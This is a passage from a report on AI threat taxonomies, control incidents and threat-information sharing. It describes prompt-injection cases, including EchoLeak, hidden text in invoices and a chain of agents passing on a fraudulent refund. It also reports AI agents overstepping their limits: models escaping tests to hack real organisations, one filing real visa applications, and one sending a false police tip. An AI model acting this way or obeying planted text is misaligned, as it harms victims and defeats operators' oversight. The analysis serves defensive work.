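Cisco responded to this by building one framework to cover everything. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, published in December 2025, contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It includes 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, which most attack taxonomies leave out.

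A shared scheme could save a lot of work. Matching five schemes to each other takes ten crosswalks, but matching each of them to a common sixth takes only five. This works only if the sixth includes every distinction in the other five and people agree to use it. If they don't, adding it raises the number of possible crosswalks to 15.

EchoLeak fits Cisco's framework fairly well. An analyst could record indirect prompt injection, data exfiltration and insecure output handling, each under a different objective. Getting past Microsoft's filter would count as "detection evasion", which Cisco files under supply chain compromise, although no supplier was involved. Cisco acknowledges that this technique can serve nearly every objective, but still gives it an identifier under supply chain compromise.

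The report also compares Cisco's framework with its rivals in seven areas. Cisco gives its own framework a "yes" in all seven, and gives ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP one each. It gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents to it three months earlier. Cisco's labels are also inconsistent. OB-002 means data theft in one passage and jailbreak in the appendix, and AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the text but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. Citing the name with the identifier avoids this ambiguity.

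### "Prompt injection" and "jailbreak"

The schemes use the same name for EchoLeak's hidden instructions, but different names for a user's role-playing prompt that gets a chatbot to write malware.

| Scheme | Instructions hidden in an email | A user's role-playing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (2025) | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, with misuse as the goal |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Jailbreak |
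| OWASP (2026) | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Cisco (December 2025) | Indirect prompt injection | Jailbreak |

Suppose a company records five cases of the first kind and ten of the second. It would report 15 prompt injections under OWASP's definition but five under Cisco's, and both figures would be correct. Under Cisco's second version, which merged the two categories, the company would report 15 again.

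Aim Labs called EchoLeak an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that outside text made the model cross a boundary of trust. Microsoft's CVE record is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and describes "Ai command injection". Neither the title nor the description contains the words "prompt injection", so searching those fields for the term would miss EchoLeak, and a classifier that relied on them might well choose sensitive information disclosure. This may help explain why OWASP found so few prompt injections in public vulnerability databases, though one record can't show how common the problem is.

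### How often do two classifiers agree?

No published study appears to have measured how often two people put the same AI attack into the same category. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compares how a language model and a human expert sorted 20 security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's set into another framework's categories.

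Voicu measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches. The version for two classifiers, Cohen's kappa, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one category dominates. If two classifiers agree on 85% of items but would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is only 0.4. Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two classifiers, and Voicu used it to compare three runs of the model and the expert together.

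| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Model against one human expert | κ = 0.847 |
| Three runs of the model and the expert, taken together | Fleiss' κ = 0.924 |
| Model against published crosswalks | κ = 0.463 (7 of 11 controls) |
| Telling apart pairs of similar controls with different purposes | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Giving the same answer after rewording | 79% |

Three of the four "raters" behind the 0.924 figure were the same model, so that figure is the least informative about human judgement, although it looks the most impressive. The comparison with published crosswalks is more worrying. It went through an intermediate framework, so some of the disagreement may come from chaining two crosswalks rather than from the model. It also covers only 11 controls, and one more match would have raised agreement from 64% to 73%.

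The model did worst on pairs of controls that used similar words for different purposes, such as assessing a threat and resisting one. A model could similarly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, since descriptions of the two share much of their vocabulary. Voicu argues that a model's score can be interpreted only alongside the rate at which human experts agree with each other. The experiment used a single expert, so it could not measure that rate. To measure agreement on attacks, researchers could begin by giving several analysts the same account of EchoLeak and asking them to divide it into steps before they label anything.

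## Threats that fit no category

A case can fail to fit a scheme for three reasons. Researchers may know of an attack that the scheme's editors have not listed. There may be no attacker, as when an agent breaks its operator's rules unprompted. Or the harm may arise only from several steps or systems together, as when one agent can read secrets, another can send email, and the two exchange messages. Adding an entry solves the first problem but does little for harms that a scheme leaves out on purpose or that no single entry can describe.

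### Five attacks missing from ATLAS

When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list of attacks with ATLAS in June 2025, they found five that ATLAS did not include. They found related entries for four of the five in NIST's 2025 index.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Closest NIST entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an unknown fact about a person whose record was in the training data | Reconstruction (.032) |
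| Property inference | Learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients who smoke | Property inference (.034) |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructs the prompt behind an output, such as a picture | Data extraction (.038) |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model so that it behaves harmfully, for example by removing its safeguards | None |
| Rowhammer | Accesses computer memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip, which can alter a model's parameters | Model extraction (.031) |

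Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry in NIST's index for code injection, in which an attacker hides a program in a model file, but they matched it to two entries in ATLAS.

An analyst may still be able to record an attack that has no name of its own. ATLAS has a broad technique for stealing information by querying a model, and Kiribuchi and colleagues match it to all attacks that gather facts about training data. Property inference could be recorded under that technique, but the record would be the same whether the attacker learned that many of a hospital's patients smoke or that a particular neighbour was a patient.

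MITRE has added dozens of techniques since June 2025, but its totals don't show whether these five are among them. The best-documented additions, from the collaboration with Zenity and the OpenClaw investigation, mostly concern agents and the software around them, so the five may still be missing. A check of the current data file would need to compare descriptions as well as names, because MITRE could cover adversarial fine-tuning by widening its entry on poisoned models. ATLAS now accepts techniques that have worked only in research, so a lack of real incidents is no longer a reason to leave the five out.

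### Control incidents

AI models can cause harm that no attacker planned. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others described models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations. NIST's taxonomy has no entry for such events because it requires an adversary, even for "misaligned outputs". OWASP's list of agent risks includes "rogue agents", but that category covers both agents that an attacker corrupted and agents that went wrong by themselves.

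In October, three US agencies gave these events a name. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an event is a control incident if it meets four conditions:

- One or more agents took the actions.
- The actions were significant.
- The actions were uninstructed.
- The actions compromised limits that the operator had set to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit.

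A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. According to a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore count as instructed, even though the operator did not want them. This keeps attacks that already have names out of the new category. The footnote excludes such actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room for mixed cases. For example, if an attacker plants text telling an agent to forward one file and the agent copies the whole archive, the attacker directed only part of what happened.

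A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery in a forbidden way may cause only a control incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a real case. In a test by Anthropic, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Hoefer concludes that the episode looks much like a control incident and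 was not a conventional intrusion. It might still count as a cybersecurity incident under US law, because the legal definition includes violations of acceptable use policies, and a website for visa applicants presumably does not permit test submissions.

The case also shows that whether an action counts as instructed depends on how it is described. Anthropic told the model to submit a form, but not that form. The same problem arises when a company asks an agent to hack a practice target and the agent hacks a real one. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made an incident possible. The operator instructed the action if "the action" means hacking in general, but nobody did if it means hacking that particular company. The narrow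 reading fits the definition better, since the definition refers to limits on the task, but investigators who use that reading should also record what the operator asked for and how it set up the test.

Taxonomies also need to identify the operator. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin discusses an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Martin stresses that the institute ran the operation. The institute's limits would therefore be the relevant ones, although a count by developer would list the incident under Anthropic and OpenAI.

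The following scenarios are invented.

| What happened | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent running warehouse robots must keep them at walking pace near people. It speeds them up to meet a deadline. | Yes | No, because no information or computer system is at risk |
| A travel-booking agent reads a hotel's web page and obeys hidden text telling it to send a customer's card number to a stranger. | No, because an adversary instructed it | Yes |
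| An agent told to break into a practice server finds an open network connection and breaks into a real company. | Yes, if its instructions covered only the practice server | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's backups overnight. It had been reading outside emails, and the log of what it read is gone. | Nobody can tell | Yes |

The agent that deleted the backups may have obeyed a planted instruction, or it may have decided that the backups were wasting space. The definition has no default category for cases where the cause is unclear. Backdoors make such cases harder to classify, because an action that looks spontaneous may have been planted. The company also has a reason to prefer calling the deletion a prompt injection, which points to an outside culprit, rather than a control incident, which suggests that its own limits failed.

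Forcing every case into "yes" or "no" would distort the totals. Suppose a company investigates 20 events and finds that eight were uninstructed, six were instructed and six have no clear cause. Control incidents, meaning the uninstructed events, then make up between 40% and 70% of the total, depending on how the company counts the unclear cases. Reporting "unknown" separately is more honest and shows how often logs are inadequate.

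Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and responding to attacks on cloud services, and so has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need their own protection. But the definition is written from the operator's point of view. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company can see the damage but not the agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether it has suffered a control incident or an ordinary attack.

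Victims may also have to wait for the operator to notice an incident. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay. The guidance does recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Events that harmed no outsider are also worth counting, because the next one might harm someone. Adding a field for who was harmed, and how badly, would meet part of the objection without changing the definition.

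### Agents that pass on instructions and credentials

In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting AI agents. Discussing this guidance, the law firm Reed Smith explains that when agents work together, an attacker who compromises one with few permissions may be able to influence a more powerful one that takes the weaker agent's output as its input.

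Suppose a retailer uses three agents. One reads customers' emails and summarises them. Another turns the summaries into tasks. A third carries out the tasks and has credentials for the payment system. A fraudster sends an email with a hidden instruction to refund $900. The reading agent includes the refund in its summary, the planning agent lists it as a task, and the payment agent, which never saw the email, sends the money.

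Existing categories describe parts of this attack. It begins with an indirect prompt injection, and OWASP's "identity and privilege abuse" fits the payment. "Insecure inter-agent communication" fits less well, because the reading agent really wrote the summary and nobody altered it in transit. These labels leave out how the steps are connected. The fraudster used an agent that could not make payments to control one that could. An analyst can use ATLAS to put the steps in order, but its technique names alone do not show which agent's permissions the attacker gained at each step.

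Agents that look safe individually can cause harm together, even without an attacker. Imagine a payroll agent that can read salaries but cannot send email, and a communications agent that can email outsiders but cannot read salaries. The payroll agent gives the communications agent a summary of staff costs to send to the company's accountants, and attaches everyone's salary by mistake. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would find nothing alarming. Willison's dangerous combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out can also be spread across three agents, none of which looks dangerous alone.

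In such chains, it is harder to tell whether an action was "uninstructed". The communications agent received its instruction from another agent, which was neither its operator nor an adversary, so its action counts as uninstructed under the official definition. The leak could therefore be a control incident if it was significant and broke an implicit limit. The retailer's refund is different because the instruction came from a fraudster and passed through other agents. An investigator has to trace an instruction to its origin before classifying the event.

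That becomes harder when agents also share credentials. If the payroll agent shares its login with another agent to save time, the salary database will record everything the other agent does under the payroll agent's name. According to Reed Smith, the guidance suggests combining the agents' separate logs into one human-readable log that includes their reasoning and tool use. Such a log would help with classification as well as repair.

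The number of channels between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. If each of n agents can message all the others, there are n(n − 1) one-way channels, so ten agents have 90 and eleven have 110. A company that checks its agents one at a time examines none of these channels.

Some broader schemes already have a heading for this. NIST's slides on AI incidents reproduce the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include "multi-agent risks" and "AI misalignment". Both the refund and the leaked salaries could go under the first heading. That would help someone find similar cases, but it would not help a defender decide which connection to cut.

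### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a complete list?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that seems to bear on all these gaps. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) asks whether a fixed set of guardrails, meaning rules and filters that block forbidden prompts, can withstand every attack. Vassilev adapts the reasoning that the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

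The proof assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that prompts are strings of text. In its ideal version, prompts can have any length and the system has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many of these, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one. The guardrails are represented by a "checker", C. It takes a statement T and a possible proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that every checker misses some truth:

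for every C, there is a true T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The argument concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.

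Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one such prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a match, then outputs that prompt. The program would consist of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. When n is large enough, the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

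Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. The theorem proves less than either claim. The true statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would produce it, and the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would evade it. Showing that every useful guardrail can be evaded would require a further argument linking unprovable statements to prompts that the filter wrongly allows.

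The practical evidence that Vassilev cites supports the conclusion better. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the words alone may not reveal which. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks succeeded almost every time against agents built on language models.

Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. With a limit, however, the number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. In practice, no organisation could test every prompt, because a model that recognises 100,000 word fragments can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments.

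Either way, the result concerns safeguards, not taxonomies. A finite list of categories can cover infinitely many cases, just as "odd" and "even" cover every whole number. "Prompt injection" can include attacks that nobody has written yet. No one can complete a list of individual malicious prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one creates another, and this argument does not depend on Gödel's work. The proof therefore does not explain why ATLAS lacked property inference, and it does not apply to an agent that breaks its limits without a malicious prompt.

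NIST advises continuing to search for new adversarial prompts, updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice for maintaining guardrails is sensible whether or not one accepts the theorem, but maintaining a taxonomy requires a different remedy for each kind of gap.

### An "other" category, faster revision or new axes

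The easiest remedy is to add an "other" category. It gives every case a place at once and stops analysts from forcing a strange event into the nearest familiar heading. It is useful only if they also describe what happened and somebody reads the descriptions, because the category may be large. In OWASP's incident record, the entries that its classifiers could not sort outnumbered those in the average category, and they could include an important type of incident that nobody had named.

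Faster revision works best for attacks that researchers already understand. MITRE could add prompt stealing in a monthly release, and analysts could use the entry the next day. But frequent changes make it harder to compare one year with the next, and they don't help when a taxonomy excludes something by design. As long as NIST's taxonomy requires an adversary, it will have no place for the visa applications, even if NIST revises it every week.

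A new axis can deal with that exclusion. NIST's *AI Incident Management* proposes separate work on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction, especially incidents of the second kind that harm national security or public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the resulting discussion among more than 400 participants, which covered harms from unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST now intends to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Because its taxonomy of attacks is a separate document, NIST could leave its scope unchanged and still give responders a way to record an incident without an attacker.

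For combined harm, an axis needs to record connections as well as causes. The table applies three possible fields to cases from this section.

| Case | Who directed the harmful action | AI's role | Path between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Nobody | Source | None reported |
| Fraudulent refund | Outside attacker | Target | Reading agent → planning agent → payment agent |
| Leaked salaries | Nobody outside the agents | Source | Payroll agent → communications agent |
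| Deleted backups | Unknown | Source, and possibly target | None reported |

These fields distinguish cases that a single "agent incident" label would merge, and an analyst can fill them in before the event has a name. They also take more work and create more chances to disagree. If two analysts agreed 90% of the time on each field, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three only 73% of the time. A scheme's editors should therefore add a field only if the answer would change how someone responds. The path between agents meets that standard because the retailer can use it to decide where to require human approval before money leaves the company.

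## Sharing threat information between companies and governments

The retailer that traced its fraudulent refund through three agents could warn other retailers before the same fraudster reached them. It would need somewhere to send the warning, a format the recipients understood, and some assurance that nobody would use the warning against it in court. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to meet these needs in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025.

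### What CISA asks companies to send

CISA wrote the playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with technology companies and other governments. CISA drew on two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in June 2024, with more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second, about an incident in the financial sector, that September. About 150 people from federal agencies, private companies and foreign governments contributed.

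Such exercises are good at exposing practical problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the victim. Without a comparison group, they can't show that a shared form speeds up the response to a real attack.

Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. CISA gives companies a checklist that covers what happened, how they noticed it, which AI system was affected, what technical traces the attacker left, what harm followed and how they responded. The playbook describes the attacker's methods in terms of tactics and techniques, the vocabulary of MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS. NIST's identifiers came out two months later, so the playbook could not have used them.

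The company also uses the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely others may share the information. Red restricts it to the individuals who receive it, amber to organisations that need it (and sometimes their clients), and green to a wider community. Clear means anyone may pass it on. NIST, NSA and CISA gave this mark to their October 2026 guidance on control incidents.

### An imagined report from an insurer

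Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to summarise claims. An analyst discovers that hidden text in a repair invoice made the assistant put a customer's details into a web address on the attacker's domain. The analyst finds 40 such invoices, all pointing to the same domain, and the insurer reports them to CISA.

| Part of the report | Form | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How far it may travel | Fixed mark | CISA works out who may see it |
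| The attacker's domain | Fixed format | Other insurers' software blocks it automatically |
| The technique, "LLM Prompt Injection" | ATLAS category | Analysts look up similar cases and tests |
| The product affected | CVE number if there is one, otherwise text | Other customers check whether they use it |
| How the attacker hid the instruction | Free text | Developers write a filter for it |
| Why the assistant could send data out | Free text | Other insurers check their own settings |
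| What the insurer still doesn't know | Free text | CISA decides what to ask next |

CISA could pass on the first three items in a machine-readable format called STIX. A STIX report consists of separate objects with links between them. One object, an "indicator", contains a pattern for software to look for:

[domain-name:value = 'claims-upload.example']

A second object describes the attack technique and can cite its ATLAS number. A link marked "indicates" connects the two objects, so software that finds the domain in a company's network records can show the analyst which technique to suspect. Recipients' computers collect new objects automatically through a companion system, TAXII.

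Mistakes in different parts of the report have different consequences. If the insurer wrote "jailbreak" instead of "prompt injection", other companies' software would still block the domain, but an analyst searching for prompt injections would miss the case. If the insurer mentioned the domain only in a paragraph of text, the analyst could find it, but the software probably wouldn't block it. And if the insurer left out how the attacker hid the instruction, readers couldn't tell from a category such as "LLM Prompt Injection" whether to look for white text, tiny print or a comment in the file.

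*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange, explains why AI needs new kinds of indicator. Ordinary security software often identifies a malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing one word of a hidden instruction produces a different hash, but the language model may follow the new version just as readily. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss ways to measure how similar a new item is to a known one.

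Looser matching also flags harmless material. Suppose another insurer receives 100,000 documents a month, of which ten contain a version of the attack. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Someone has to check the flagged documents, and can use the written explanation of the attack to know what to look for.

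The whole process might take nine days, with these invented times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The insurer's lawyers approve the report | 6 days |
| Staff choose the ATLAS technique | 1 hour |
| CISA checks the report and removes identifying details | 2 days |
| Other insurers act on it | 1 day |

Agreed categories might shorten the second step and help CISA and the recipients understand the report sooner. They would not shorten the six days with the lawyers, which would take up about two thirds of the total time.

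### What the law protects

Lawyers advising a company on sharing threat information would look first at the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, provided they follow its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public records requests.

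The Act's protection applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". It defines a cybersecurity threat as, roughly, an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. The definition excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. Congress wrote it before companies sold general-purpose chatbots, and on a plain reading it covers some AI cases much better than others.

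| What a company wants to share | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| The domain and hidden text that attackers used to steal claims data | Yes |
| A prompt that gets a consumer chatbot to write a scam letter | Doubtful, since the user may only have broken the terms of service |
| Records of an agent that broke into an outside server uninstructed | Probably, although Congress had human intruders in mind |
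| A test result suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Probably not, because no computer system is under threat |

A wrong label would matter more here than in ATLAS, where an analyst can correct a misfiled technique the next day. A company cannot take back a disclosure that falls outside the Act's definition, so a cautious lawyer may allow the insurer's report but hold back the jailbreak, even if other companies would find the jailbreak more useful.

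Companies also cannot be sure that the Act will last. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a temporary extension. Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the government worries it knows too little about mounting threats, and that the problem could worsen if "a key law expires" (almost certainly this Act). On 7 December 2026, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and find lawful ways to encourage voluntary sharing. Involving regulators makes sense because a company may hesitate to describe its failures to a government that can punish it for them, but the agencies' encouragement is a weak substitute for legal protection.

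### MITRE's scheme, the AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

Companies can share threat information through MITRE without dealing directly with a regulator. In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing as part of its Secure AI project. Companies submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the reports to trusted members. This puts into practice Clancy's argument that organisations share real cases only with a neutral party. Confidentiality also makes the scheme hard for outsiders to assess, because the public number of ATLAS case studies doesn't show how many reports members exchange or whether anyone acts on them.

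The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another body, the AI-ISAC, which would be an information sharing and analysis centre like those that banks and water companies already have. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up to share intelligence on AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which includes power, water and hospitals. Each existing centre serves one industry, but the AI-ISAC would cover a technology that all of these industries use, so a hospital and a bank with the same AI assistant could each learn from attacks on the other.

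In June 2026, Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with a different job. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs it to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. The order does not mention the AI-ISAC. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the help of other agencies, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

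At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). Gold Eagle also could not direct companies to fix anything. The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first.

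These criticisms concern authority and trust. Vocabulary is a smaller problem for Gold Eagle, because CVE numbers already identify most of the flaws it handles. CVE numbers would suit the insurer's case less well, because if the assistant obeyed hidden text, as in EchoLeak, and did so because language models generally do, there might be no single patch to distribute.

CISA's role has also become less clear. It helped set up Gold Eagle but was missing from a later White House AI task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That same October, it co-wrote the guidance on control incidents, which also recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A company trying to follow this advice may be unsure whether to call CISA, the NSA, NIST, Gold Eagle, its industry's sharing centre or all of them.

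### What the workshop left unresolved

Participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 discussed how organisations manage AI incidents, where they are unprepared and which organisation is responsible for what. NIST published the findings in November as IR 8621. Its areas for future work include information sharing, monitoring, collecting evidence, and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users. NIST also wants to explore new resources to help developers prepare for incidents.

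The insurer's case shows why responsibilities are unclear. The insurer can see that customer data left its network. The model's developer may see from its records that the same hidden text has reached several customers, but not what those customers lost. The claims handler who read the assistant's summary may have noticed nothing. If the insurer waits for the developer to warn others while the developer waits for the insurer to confirm the damage, neither will send a report, even if both agree that the attack was a prompt injection.

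NIST's slides for the workshop listed seven existing resources that participants could already draw on, including an international standard, a guidebook from the investment organisation IQT, an incident response book from Japan's AI Safety Institute, and ATLAS. Because the workshop had so many participants, its findings are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how often unclear responsibilities delay a response, or by how much.

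*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, FMF (2026), a presentation to the workshop, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. It describes sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, meant to help everyone learn. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an incident, usually within a deadline. Response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for leading AI developers, runs a channel for sharing but takes no part in compulsory reporting.

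The forum's members share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with advanced cyberattacks or biological weapons. The forum gives jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of vulnerabilities. NIST and MITRE classify both as attacker actions, so a company reporting the same poisoning case to the forum and to MITRE would describe it as a vulnerability to the forum and as a technique to MITRE. People can reconcile the two descriptions, but software that combined the records would need a rule for doing so.

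The forum warns against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers a duty to report. Its members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in giving this warning. The warning is still sensible, because a company will ask competitors about strange prompts less often if each question could start a legal reporting deadline.

### Compulsory reports in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some reports mandatory. It covers products with digital elements, including software, and its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Each report goes through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA.

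Under this arrangement, a vulnerability has to be reported only if it is actively exploited, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw like EchoLeak, which no attacker is known to have used, would not have to be reported, but a flaw behind the insurer's 40 invoices would if it were in a product that the Act covers.

The Frontier Model Forum also advises against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The staged reports partly address that objection, because a manufacturer can first report that an attack is happening and explain it later. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer may know which product attackers are exploiting but not whether to call the method prompt injection. Requiring it to name a precise technique at that point would encourage guessing.

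Mandatory reporting overcomes a company's reluctance to admit a problem, which a shared vocabulary cannot do. But it covers only events that meet the legal test, while a voluntary scheme can also accept near-misses and suspicions about incidents that the company only partly understands. The two can work together if companies know which one they are reporting under.

### "Super Intelligence" as a test of shared words

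On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered US federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", unintentionally setting up a test of how much a shared word matters. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers exactly what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old words.

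NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) takes its title from a 2026 policy, and NIST last modified the page on 30 September, the day after the order. In October, the State Department extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

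Other agencies were less consistent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the Pentagon announced a project in the old terms a day after the order, and that recent press releases from the health department did not use the new ones. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as a single word. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

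*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that officials were mostly complying with the rebrand by 6 December, but some pages still mixed "superintelligence" and "AI". A State Department page, for example, introduced an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor, meanwhile, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A company that reports the same incident to the federal and California governments may now need to use a different term in each report.

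Having two words for the same thing is a small nuisance. A one-line note is enough to match them, and the order provides one by pointing to the existing definition. Someone searching for earlier incidents can enter both terms. The Trade Commission's spelling creates a harder problem, because "superintelligence" already means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds. An agency that received a report of a "superintelligence incident" would have to read it to find out whether it involved such an intellect or an ordinary system, such as a spam filter.

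Threat taxonomies sometimes use different names for much the same attack, and sometimes define the same name differently. "Model theft" and "model extraction" are near-synonyms that can be matched in a table. Matching "prompt injection" takes more care because OWASP and Cisco's first scheme define it differently. Agreeing on definitions is therefore more useful than agreeing on names.

The legal definition may change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose legislation defining the new term. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, and a proposal would take effect only if Congress passed it. Giella cites a post on X in which Representative Ted Lieu of California said not to expect Congress to adopt the term, except for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". The term is now an easily translated synonym for AI, but it would have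 two official meanings if Congress used it only for those models while agencies continued to apply it to all AI.

The evidence from this test is limited, because journalists have counted words on web pages and in press releases but nobody appears to have measured whether the change delayed an incident report or sent one to the wrong place. Wiley describes a risk of wider effects if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, but does not claim that this has happened.

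### How much would a common vocabulary help?

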